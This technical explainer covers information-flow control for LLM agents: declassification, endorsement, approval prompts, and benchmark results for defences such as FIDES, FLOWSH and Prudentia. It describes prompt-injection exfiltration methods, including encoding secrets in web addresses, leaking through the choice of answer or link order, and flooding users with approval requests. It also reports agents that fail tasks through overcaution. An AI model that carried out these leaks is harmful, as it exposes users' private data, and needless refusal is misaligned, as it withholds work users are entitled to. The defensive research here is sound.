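Robust declassification compares the runs in each row to see whether the attacker can tell two secrets apart. Transparent endorsement compares the runs in each column. If two attacks give the same trusted result for one secret, they must also agree for every other secret, except those that Cecchetti and colleagues consider uninteresting. Bob's attacks agree when Alice bids 100 and disagree when she bids 200, so a secret has influenced what the auctioneer endorsed.

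With the four simple labels, a program may endorse (U,L) data but not (U,H) data. Robust declassification already stops it from declassifying (U,H) data. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their language, (U,H) data therefore has to stay both secret and untrusted.

Nonmalleable information flow combines the two requirements. An endorsed value is supposed to influence later releases, but the original version of robust declassification would count that influence as an attack. Nonmalleable information flow therefore compares only attacks that have led to the same endorsed values so far, and requires them to have the same effect on the next release. The rule for endorsements after a declassification mirrors this one.

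Kanniwadi and Myers restated all this in 2026 in terms of what they call mauling, which means changing untrusted data as a function of other data, possibly including data the attacker cannot see. Bob mauls when he adds one to Alice's hidden bid. A program c satisfies nonmalleable information flow if an attacker who can maul has no advantage over one who cannot:

∀ A_r ∈ Atk_real. ∃ A_i ∈ Atk_nmif. ⟦c | A_r⟧ ≈ ⟦c | A_i⟧

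This is their definition of robust declassification with a different set of weaker attackers, Atk_nmif. They define four requirements by varying what the weaker attacker can do:

| Requirement | Can the weaker attacker change untrusted data? | Can it read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| noninterference | no | no |
| robust declassification | no | yes |
| transparent endorsement | only to values it supplies itself | no |
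| nonmalleable information flow | only to values it supplies itself | yes |

A Bob who cannot maul can bid 101 or 201, but his bid cannot depend on Alice's. He can't match the real Bob's bid for every bid she might make, so the auction fails.

In this version, nonmalleable information flow is more lenient than robust declassification, since an attacker who doesn't change what is released doesn't maul either. The more lenient requirement seems right for the price-list agent, because the stranger changes what the agent releases only by asking for a list, which requires no mauling.

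### The same condition in an agent

Cecchetti and colleagues were not writing about language models, so applying their condition to agents is an extrapolation, though a fairly direct one. Let W be the set of people who might have influenced a piece of data and S the set of its authorised readers. An endorsement is transparent if:

W ⊆ S

The stranger's email passes because the stranger wrote it, and both Alex and the stranger can read it. If a quarantined model reads only this email and answers "schools" or "hospitals", the agent can endorse the answer, because the stranger could have known everything that went into it.

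Now suppose that the quarantined model reads Alex's whole mailbox, which includes Priya's preview of the sales figures. The stranger and Priya may both have influenced the answer, but only Alex is authorised to read it, since {Alex,stranger} ∩ {Alex,Priya} = {Alex}, so the condition fails. A planted instruction could make the model answer "schools" if sales rose and "hospitals" if they fell, and the stranger would learn which had happened from the price list that arrives. Both answers look harmless and would pass any check on their form, but they leak information because the model had read the sales figures.

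Web addresses are more dangerous because they can hold much more data. If a model has read both secrets and planted text, any address it composes is (U,H), and the planted text may have included an instruction to encode the secrets in the address. Approving the address because it looks reasonable is a non-transparent endorsement, because the attacker, like Bob, has influenced a value that depends on data they couldn't see.

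Looking at the address more closely may not help. The third insecure program in the 2017 paper, which Cecchetti and colleagues take from Wittbold and Johnson, shows how well a secret can hide. The program picks a random secret bit x and shows it to an insider, who is allowed to see secrets. It then reads a bit y from the insider and publishes x ⊕ y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. This looks safe, because the random bit should conceal y. But an attacker who controls the insider's reply can send y = s ⊕ x, where s is some other secret bit. The program then publishes:

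x ⊕ (s ⊕ x) = s

Neither x nor y reveals s on its own. Similarly, a secret in a web address could look like a random session number.

An agent could instead follow only links that it copies unchanged from a stranger's page. The stranger could already read those links, so the links themselves contain no secrets from the stranger. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude worked anyway, because the model chose the order in which to follow the links after it had learned the user's name. Cecchetti and colleagues' typing rule for endorsement also covers this case, because it accounts for secrets that influenced the decision to endorse as well as those in the data. An agent that followed the rule would have to pick its links before it read anything private.

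Making endorsements easy to find also helps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for agents in which endorsing something requires an explicit instruction that a reviewer can look for. They contrast this with FIDES, which makes an exception for short typed answers. They say that one can't tell on a given run of FIDES whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a leak. They also prove that an endorsement in their language weakens the guarantee about integrity but not the one about confidentiality.

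A system that uses the "either" rule loses this separation, because endorsing a secret also permits its release. Endorsement turns a (U,H) value into (T,H), and the rule lets an agent send (T,H) data to anyone.

### Asking the user

Most agents handle difficult cases by asking the user. In information-flow terms, the user's approval can do different things:

| Call awaiting approval | Effect of approving it |
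|---|---|
| sends secrets to an outside recipient from a (T,H) context | declassification |
| changes a file from a (U,L) context | endorsement |
| sends secrets to an outside recipient from a (U,H) context | both |

The "either" rule prompts the user only when a (U,H) context would send data to an outside recipient, so each prompt asks the user to declassify and endorse at once. Nonmalleable information flow, taken literally, forbids this. That seems too strict, because Alex is entitled to share Alex's own secrets and can read the message before it is sent. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the rule with nonmalleable information flow is to treat the message as newly supplied by Alex, a trusted person who would have been willing to write those exact words. This only makes sense if Alex has read the message and understood what it reveals.

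There is reason to doubt that users do this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention as the prompts pile up. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The same users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

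A high approval rate proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. In a more informative experiment from the later post, paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, but a real user on a long task will also see many prompts.

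Some users approve tool calls before they are made. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is the broadest form of endorsement, because planted text can then determine which command the approval covers.

The content of the prompt matters as well. Kim and colleagues point out that an ordinary prompt shows a command without making clear that it will send a confidential file to somebody else's server. Their shell, FLOWSH, works out a command's effects by running it in isolation. It holds back any file changes that break the policy until the user decides on them. A network request can't be undone, so FLOWSH doesn't send it and reports the blocked destination to the agent. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination for its next command. The user presumably has to decide before seeing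 exactly what that command will send.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model approve or block each call. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so it never reads a planted email. The email can still influence it through the calls that the agent makes after reading it. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. In an earlier test with 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration, it missed 5.7%. The classifier is considerably better than an inattentive user, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that labels are meant to provide.

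### Checking a value against an expectation

Seip and colleagues propose a way to endorse values without asking a person or trusting a model's opinion of them. Their agent handles the package name from the forum post in two steps:

1. A component that never sees the name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. The expectation can be one value, a list of values or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code compares the name with the expectation. If they match, the agent treats the name as trusted.

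The trusted source can be the main model's general knowledge, which may already include the packages that print coloured text. An attacker who edits the forum post can make the check fail, but can't make it accept a name of their choosing. Seip and colleagues explain that the agent shouldn't simply ask another model whether the name is right, because an attacker could plant a "name" that consists of an argument for accepting it.

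This would suit the price-list request. The expectation is a list of two names, and the stranger can choose between them, which is all Alex wanted to allow. The approach works less well when no trusted source contains the answer. If the stranger asks Alex's agent to send the list to a colleague at a new address, there may be nothing to compare the address with.

The check also doesn't make an endorsement transparent. If the model that extracted the name had also read Alex's private mail, its choice between two acceptable names could still reveal something about that mail.

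### Releases for one field or one message

An endorsement can also do harm if the agent later uses the endorsed value for something else. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* calls this authority laundering. In one example, an agent reads the log of an automated software test, parts of which an attacker may have written. The agent can properly use the log to learn which file failed, but the log's contents shouldn't determine which tool it uses, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt.

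The trusted declassifiers in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* limit what untrusted text can influence by giving each release a type and a single destination field. If the model proposes a file path from an untrusted log, the declassifier puts the path into a standard form and checks it against the current state of the project. The released path can fill in the path of the file to edit, but not the tool name or the approval field. The agent may quote the log in a comment without a release, but if another agent later reads the comment, the quotation counts as untrusted again.

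The design tracks what influenced a choice as well as where the text came from. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but the choice is untrusted if the log led the model to pick it. The call as a whole also needs a permit, which the system uses up before the tool runs so that planted text can't make the agent repeat an authorised action. The requirement for a trusted program point in the 2006 typing rules serves a similar purpose.

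These rules deal with authority, and their checks are only as reliable as the trusted code that performs them. The rules don't seem to address transparency, since the model may have read secrets before it proposed the path.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, shows how easily an endorsement can spread from one use to another. Before an untrusted value reaches any tool for the first time, including as part of a web address or search query, the user must confirm those exact characters for that exact tool. But once the user has endorsed a value for any purpose, even just to let the model reason with it, the model can copy it into a web address or search without asking again. *PerMIT* discloses this gap and offers a stricter setting that closes it, but the user must then confirm the value separately for each tool.

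*Agent libOS* limits each approval to a single message. It ties this one-shot release to the exact content and recipient, the versions and labels of the files the content came from, and a deadline. If a file changes after the user approves the message, the release no longer applies. Sending the message uses up the release, and if a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the system treats the release as used. The original data keeps its labels, so the next message needs its own check.

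Such a release declassifies data but doesn't endorse it. In simplified form, *Agent libOS* lets data out if:

(the recipient has clearance or the user grants an exact release) and integrity ≥ the tool's minimum

The user's approval can replace the recipient's clearance, but it cannot raise the integrity of the data. If the email tool requires trusted data, Alex can't approve a message that an agent wrote in a (U,H) context, even if it is harmless. This restriction respects nonmalleable information flow, but Alex would have to write the message without the agent's help. If the tool accepts untrusted data, Alex can approve the message, and its safety then depends on whether Alex notices what is in it.

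## What enforcement costs in tasks, approvals and time

Label checks stop leaks by blocking tool calls, including some the user wanted. Costa and colleagues measured both effects in 2025 with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. In the version they chose, the planted text tells the agent which tools to call.

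AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their labels therefore cover every one of those attacks. A company labelling its own data would have no list of attacks to work from.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, but never against FIDES with its policies switched on. Without the policies, FIDES still hid untrusted data in variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because the model could open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

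These counts leave out some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. In some, the policy blocked the agent's tool call. In others, the attack did something the policies allow, such as adding an event with no guests to the user's calendar.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it, averaged over five runs:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
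|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Banking and Slack lost the most because in over 40% of their tasks, the agent can't know what to do until it has read untrusted data. In many banking tasks, for example, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. The ordinary agent lost nothing in travel, where many tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret reaches an outside recipient.

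Hiding data recovered 22 points in the workspace, 15 in banking and 28 on Slack, but it lowered the score by 32 points in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1.

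The agents completed some of these tasks by luck. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions, so the model received only amounts and dates. It flagged a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the call, and AgentDojo counted the task as done.

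RTBAS, which removes irrelevant text from the conversation, had a similar weakness. Zhong and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and had it skip every call that needed the user's approval. Without attacks, it lost 7.4% of completed tasks with the attention screener and 10% with the language-model screener. On Slack, it completed only 33% and 22% of tasks, respectively. Zhong and colleagues explain that Slack tasks often involve acting on the contents of an untrusted website, which they consider inherently unsafe without confirmation.

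### The same benchmark with newer models

The attack counts from 2025 are out of date. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 0.2% of 935 AgentDojo attacks of the usual kind, with planted instructions, succeeded against a GPT-5.2 agent with no defence beyond the model's own training. Zhou and colleagues found that four newer models resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack environment without any policies.

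These results don't show that agents can do without label checks, because AgentDojo's attacks are public and fixed, while a real attacker can keep changing the injected text. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

Enforcement still reduces the number of tasks completed, although the attacks have become less effective. Zhou and colleagues gave the 21 Slack tasks to ELBA, their system of sub-agents with separate labels. It completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them. They also tested CaMeL, an earlier system in which the model writes its whole plan as a program before reading any data. It completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them.

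ELBA's best score with policies is 10 out of 21 (48%), the same percentage FIDES achieved on Slack with GPT-4o. The match is partly a coincidence because the two systems use different policies, but it suggests that a better model doesn't recover much of what a policy blocks if the model plans without regard to the policy.

With so few tasks, comparisons between the systems are also uncertain. When both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with policies and no attack, ELBA completed 9 tasks and CaMeL 6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in CaMeL's favour to 34 percentage points in ELBA's.

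### How FLOWSH labels a command

Each tool in AgentDojo does one predictable thing, such as sending a message. Many agents now do much of their work in a shell, where a single command can read hundreds of files, run other programs and contact several servers. An application can't reliably work out from the text of a command like `python report.py` what it will do. FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built for agents, therefore runs the command in a sandbox, watches what it touches, and calculates a label from that:

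ℓ_sh(c) = ℓ_ctx ⊔ ℓ_arg ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)

Here ℓ_sh(c) is the label of command c and ℓ_ctx is the agent's context label. ℓ_arg applies only if the agent passes hidden variables to the command, and it includes their labels. The last two terms join the labels of every file f that the command opens and every server e that it contacts. A monitor inside the operating system records the files. All of the command's network traffic has to pass through a proxy, which records the servers.

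Suppose an agent in a (T,L) context runs a command that downloads a script from a public website and runs it, and the script opens a private design document. The label becomes:

(T,L) ⊔ (U,L) ⊔ (T,H) = (U,H)

The model hasn't read the script or the document, so the agent's context label is still (T,L). If the application checked only that label, it would let the script send the document anywhere.

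FLOWSH gives the same (U,H) label to the command's output and to every file the command creates. It stores each file's label with the file, where commands can't change it, so the label still applies if the agent opens the file in a later conversation. By default, FLOWSH treats a file with no stored label as untrusted and readable only by the user.

The method is cautious. FLOWSH counts opening a file as reading all of it, even if the command reads none of it. It gives each website one label, so it can't distinguish a trusted project on GitHub from a stranger's. If the monitor fails to record a file access, FLOWSH assumes the command may have read anything.

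### Requests before sending, files afterwards

FLOWSH checks a network request before it leaves, because nobody can recall data that a server has already received. The proxy holds the request while FLOWSH pauses the command to process the record of files opened so far. The request goes out only if the policy allows the resulting label to reach that server. The downloaded script could therefore contact another public website before opening the design document, while the label is still (U,L), but not afterwards.

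FLOWSH waits until a command finishes to check its file changes against the final label, because it can still discard them. Until then, the command writes to a temporary layer over the real files, where it can use its own changes but other programs can't. If any change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects all the changes together, because accepting only some could do damage. For instance, if a command renames a file and updates a protected settings file that refers to it, accepting only the rename would leave the old name in the settings.

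FLOWSH waits until a command ends and then applies one final label, ignoring the order of reads and writes. It therefore labels a file as secret even if the command wrote the file before opening anything secret.

### The FLOWSH experiment

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office and programming tasks, which they call knowledge tasks. These include planning a week around the user's calendar, reproducing a bug reported on GitHub, and checking the references in an unpublished paper. They also used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of shell work that contains no attacks. For each defence, the agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted every task three times, for a total of 51 runs of the knowledge tasks and 267 of Terminal-Bench.

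Nineteen attack cases were based on the knowledge tasks. In eight, the attacker tried to send private data to their own server, and in the other 11, the attacker tried to overwrite a protected file that would later run code. Once the planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on whether GPT-6.2 Sol would have resisted the attack.

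The experiment compared FLOWSH with four other defences:

- The lax sandbox allows everything.
- The standard sandbox follows default settings from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It protects important files and allows network access only to common development sites.
- The strict sandbox lets commands read files but not write them, and allows network access only to sites that distribute software packages.
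- Naive label tracking labels the output of every command (U,H), because it can't see what the command did.

Each defence ran once unattended and once with a simulated approver, which refused every call that planted text had influenced and accepted all others.

### Completed tasks and approvals

With the approver present, a defence had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. For the lax and standard sandboxes, this meant asking before every shell command. The table covers runs without attacks:

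| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| naive label tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH required about a sixth as many approvals per completed task as the lax sandbox on knowledge tasks, and less than a twentieth as many on Terminal-Bench. The lax sandbox required approval even for commands that only read files. Many products run such commands without approval, so their users would see a somewhat smaller improvement.

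FLOWSH's completion rate on Terminal-Bench was about 10 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's, a difference of 26 runs. FLOWSH ends every process when a command finishes, and 21 runs failed because the task needed a process, such as a server, to keep running in the background. Most of the gap therefore seems to have little to do with labels. A later version could presumably keep these processes running without changing the policy.

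FLOWSH failed six runs of the knowledge tasks, apparently because the agent was too careful. In some, the agent didn't open a link from an untrusted GitHub issue, although the task required it. In others, it restricted the network access of software it had downloaded, which kept the software from working.

No attack succeeded under any defence with the perfect approver, so those runs can't show which defence is safest, but they do show how many approval requests a user would have to answer before reaching the dangerous one. The lax sandbox made an average of 4.1 requests per attack and FLOWSH made 1.2. In 39 of 45 attacks, FLOWSH's first request was about the attack itself. The difference could matter a great deal with real users, who refuse dangerous commands less often as requests accumulate. Kim and colleagues did not test whether FLOWSH's requests help people decide correctly.

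The unattended runs give a clearer test of security. Here, FLOWSH and naive label tracking blocked anything that would have needed approval:

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
| standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| naive label tracking | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
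| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

The number of attacks varies because Kim and colleagues left out runs in which the planted text never reached a model.

FLOWSH completed the most tasks of the three defences that stopped every attack. Its lead over the strict sandbox was small on the knowledge tasks (30 completed runs against 24) but very large on Terminal-Bench, where an agent can do little without writing files.

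The standard sandbox completed more knowledge tasks than FLOWSH and stopped most attacks, but the experiment only included attacks that sent private data to the attacker's own server, which was not on the sandbox's list of allowed sites. A fixed list can't stop attacks that send data through an allowed site. In the Superhuman leak, for example, the attacker used a Google form because the application allowed images from Google's document site.

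### Where the cost falls

The most informative result comes from sorting the knowledge tasks by the labels of the data they need. A task belongs in the (U,H) row, for example, if the join of all its required inputs is (U,H). The table gives the number of FLOWSH runs that succeeded:

| Data the task needs | Number of tasks | With approver | Approvals per completed task | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
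| (T,L) | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| (T,H) | 5 | 15 of 15 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| (U,L) | 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| (U,H) | 9 | 21 of 27 (77.8%) | 2.48 | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |

All failures and approval requests were in the bottom row. FLOWSH completed 15 fewer runs unattended than with the approver, and all 15 were on tasks that combined untrusted and secret data.

The lax sandbox shows how many of these tasks the agent could do without any protection. Running there unattended, the agent failed only the three runs of one (U,H) task, which was to fix a bug from a GitHub issue. It therefore completed the other 24 of the 27 (U,H) runs, or 89%, compared with 22% under FLOWSH.

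Enforcement affects this group because FLOWSH applies the "either" rule to network requests, which blocks only calls that would send data from a (U,H) context to an outside recipient. In 18 of the 21 unattended failures, FLOWSH had blocked a network request that broke the confidentiality policy or a call to another service that needed approval.

A (U,H) task can still succeed if everyone who receives the data is already allowed to read it, or if the agent only has to write files in its working folder.

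Kim and colleagues wrote six of the tasks in two versions, one with only trusted data and one with some untrusted data. In one pair, the agent answers questions about a security problem, then schedules a meeting. It finds the solution in an internal review in the trusted version and on an outside website in the untrusted one. Unattended, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs of the six trusted versions, but only 12 of 33 runs of the tasks that used untrusted data. Five of the six trusted versions involve secrets, so secrecy alone caused no failures.

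FLOWSH's settings can forbid an agent from sending secrets to outside recipients even from a trusted context, which would catch a model that sends private data by mistake. Kim and colleagues expect this to require more approvals but did not measure how many.

The sample is too small to give precise rates. Three runs of the same task are not three independent tests, so it is safer to count tasks. If n tasks all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is:

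1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The figure is 31% for the eight tasks outside the (U,H) group and 78% for the two (U,L) tasks alone. These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of what people ask agents to do, but Kim and colleagues designed them by hand.

The general pattern is more reliable than the rates because it follows from the rule. FLOWSH can't block a network request from an agent that has read only public data. It could still block some (U,L) tasks, since an agent in an untrusted context needs approval to change files outside its working and temporary folders. Neither of the two (U,L) tasks ran into this restriction.

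The 22.2% figure depends much more on the choice of tasks. An assistant that mostly answers strangers' emails might do worse, because nearly every reply goes from a (U,H) context to an outside recipient. A coding agent that works on public software should lose little. The Terminal-Bench results seem to support this, since the task files start as (T,L) and FLOWSH's completion rate fell only from 67.8% to 61.8% without an approver.

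*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) concludes that strict enforcement prevents some tasks from being completed mainly because policies are incomplete. Some of FLOWSH's failures would fit this description, since FLOWSH would have let the request through if the user had listed the destination as an authorised reader beforehand. But someone has to foresee which destinations a task will need, and each one added gives an attacker another place to send the data.

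### Time and tokens

A shell command took between 412 and 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Most of the extra time went on monitoring what the command read and looking up the labels. Commands that used the network took longest, because FLOWSH has to do some of this work again before each request.

The effect on a whole task was smaller, since the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. These are the averages for completed tasks with the approver present:

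| | Lax sandbox | FLOWSH | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge tasks, time | 52.0 s | 64.7 s | 25% |
| knowledge tasks, tokens | 91,000 | 141,000 | 55% |
| Terminal-Bench, time | 93.7 s | 125.5 s | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench, tokens | 45,000 | 55,000 | 24% |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token. FLOWSH uses more tokens partly because every query to the model includes extra instructions about labels and variables. On the knowledge tasks, the agent also made more queries per task, 17.9 instead of 14.3.

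The approver was simulated, so these times presumably exclude any wait for a person. FLOWSH takes about 13 seconds longer on a knowledge task but requires 5.5 fewer approvals, so it saves time overall with a real user who takes more than about 2.3 seconds to answer each request. For Terminal-Bench, the break-even point is about 3.4 seconds, and anyone who reads the prompts properly will take longer than that.

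Other designs have higher overheads. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that RTBAS took 8.7 or 9.7 seconds per task, depending on the screener, compared with 4.4 seconds for an unprotected agent, and used roughly twice as many tokens. The attention screener has the model write each response twice, once to see which text mattered and again after removing the rest. Zhou and colleagues report that ELBA takes about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again after reading new data.

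### Counting what an agent can do alone

Most of these comparisons use an unprotected agent as the baseline. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this is unfair to label checks, because real products usually ask the user before a consequential action. Earlier evaluations compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected agent that did not need it. The fall in AgentDojo's banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% comes from such a comparison.

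They propose two measures that count approvals as a cost. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy check and so need approval. The approval load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes. The second measure is the proportion of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = (1/n) × |{i : task i is completed and v(τᵢ) ≤ k}|

TCR stands for task completion rate, n is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the agent's run on task i. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 5. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@4 is 75%.

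Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. It gives the model its current context label and the policy for each tool, requires the model to explain its plan before opening a hidden variable, and lets it ask the user to endorse untrusted data instead of approving each later call. If an email from an untrusted sender contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions.

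They tested four agents on AgentDojo. With GPT-5, the averages over the whole benchmark were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| ordinary, asks only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

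The first two rows compare the same agent on the same tasks, with and without label checks. The checks removed about a fifth of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia needed far fewer approvals than either, and could complete nearly three quarters of the tasks with no help.

Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, FIDES improved by 7 points and Prudentia by 30. A stronger model seems to help much more if it has access to the rules and can plan around them.

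The approval load can mislead when agents complete different numbers of tasks. It ignores failed tasks, so an agent that gave up on every difficult one would have a low load. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but it completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent.

The measures also count all approvals equally. Approving a payment permits only that payment, whereas endorsing an email lets its author influence every later call in the task. If the user overlooks a planted instruction among the ten items on the to-do list, the agent can follow it without asking again. Users therefore answer fewer questions with Prudentia, but a wrong answer can do more harm. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in advance in the same way, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

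Prudentia and the FIDES experiments use the same policies, which ignore whether a call's arguments are trusted. Policies that also checked the arguments would require more approvals in both systems, though nobody seems to have measured how many more.

Prudentia did even better on a second benchmark, WASP, but the tasks were easier. The agent uses simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for hosting software projects, and only has to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models tested, because planted instructions could not distract it. But neither task requires the agent to read what strangers have written, so WASP doesn't test the situation in which label checks interfere most with the agent's work.

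Agents that plan around the rules process much more text. On banking tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, the average input grew from about 800 tokens for the ordinary agent with label checks to 5,400 for FIDES and 31,900 for Prudentia, and the average number of turns rose from 2.6 to 3.4 and 7.9. With GPT-4o, Prudentia still cost only 4 to 6 US cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with about 1 cent or less for the ordinary agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and most of the input was text that the provider could reuse from earlier queries.

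Most of these approval counts come from runs without attacks. An attacker who controls the model could flood the user with requests, hoping the user eventually accepts one without reading it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that a fixed limit on the number of requests restores a bound on what such an attacker can achieve. It also finds that human approval helps only after strict automatic checks, and that it becomes less effective when there are too many requests.

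## Releases that pass the test and are still wrong

An agent can stop every attack in these experiments and still release private data it should have withheld. Robust declassification restricts who can influence a release, but it does not limit how much the agent releases or require the release to be sensible. In 2006, Myers and colleagues wrote that they did not intend robustness as "a complete answer" to whether a release is secure, and they listed several other properties that researchers could use alongside it.

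### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules that researchers have proposed for releasing secrets by four questions:

- **What** does the system release? A rule might let it reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else about the number.
- **Who** controls the release? Robust declassification belongs here.
- **Where** does the release happen? A rule might confine it to certain lines of code, or make every secret pass through an approved component.
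- **When** does it happen? A rule might hold back a software key until the customer has paid.

A system can follow one kind of rule and still leak information because it lacks another kind. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a policy allows the release of up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase, for record-keeping. The policy doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them asks for four different digits each time and has the full 16-digit number after four purchases.

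Robust declassification would rule this out, because the attacker's choice affects what the attacker learns. But it would allow a shop to print all 16 digits in a public log every time, as long as no attacker could affect the printing. Sabelfeld and Sands note that robust declassification treats any leak as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. The shop needs both a four-digit limit and a trusted choice of which four digits to print.

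### Limiting what a program releases

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers define a requirement that sets such a limit. The programmer marks each expression whose value the program may release. These expressions, called escape hatches, form the policy, and the program must reveal nothing else about its secrets.

For a program c with escape hatches e₁ to eₙ, take any two starting memories M₁ and M₂ that agree on all public data. Delimited release requires:

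(every eᵢ has the same value in M₁ and M₂) ⟹ ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c⟩

Here ≈ means that the public variables end up the same if both runs finish. If every escape hatch has the same value for two secrets, the program's public results must also be the same for both.

One of the examples in Sabelfeld and Myers is a program that publishes the average salary of a group of employees. Suppose there are only two, Alice and Bob:

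| Program | Alice $50,000, Bob $90,000 | Alice $90,000, Bob $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| publish the average | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| copy Alice's salary over Bob's, then publish the average | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The escape hatch is the average of the starting salaries, which is $70,000 in both columns, so delimited release requires the two results in each row to match. The program in the bottom row fails because it publishes Alice's salary. Robust declassification would accept both programs if nobody untrusted could influence them. Delimited release can therefore detect leaks written by a careless or dishonest programmer whom robust declassification treats as trusted.

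Delimited release also rejects programs that leak a secret a little at a time. For example, a shopping program is allowed to reveal whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough money for an item. If there is enough, the program moves the price from the wallet to a public total. A malicious version tries a series of prices, each half the one before. If the wallet holds $13, the program takes $8 and then $4, fails to take $2, and takes the last $1. The public total is now $13, the secret starting balance. Delimited release rejects this version because the policy allows only one comparison, between the starting balance and the starting price.

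Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the requirement with typing rules that stop a program from changing a variable before using it in a declassification. Both attacks break this restriction.

Delimited release allows a program to release every marked expression, so it can't express a policy of releasing either of two secrets but not both. It also doesn't control who chooses between them, so Sabelfeld and Myers suggest combining it with robust declassification.

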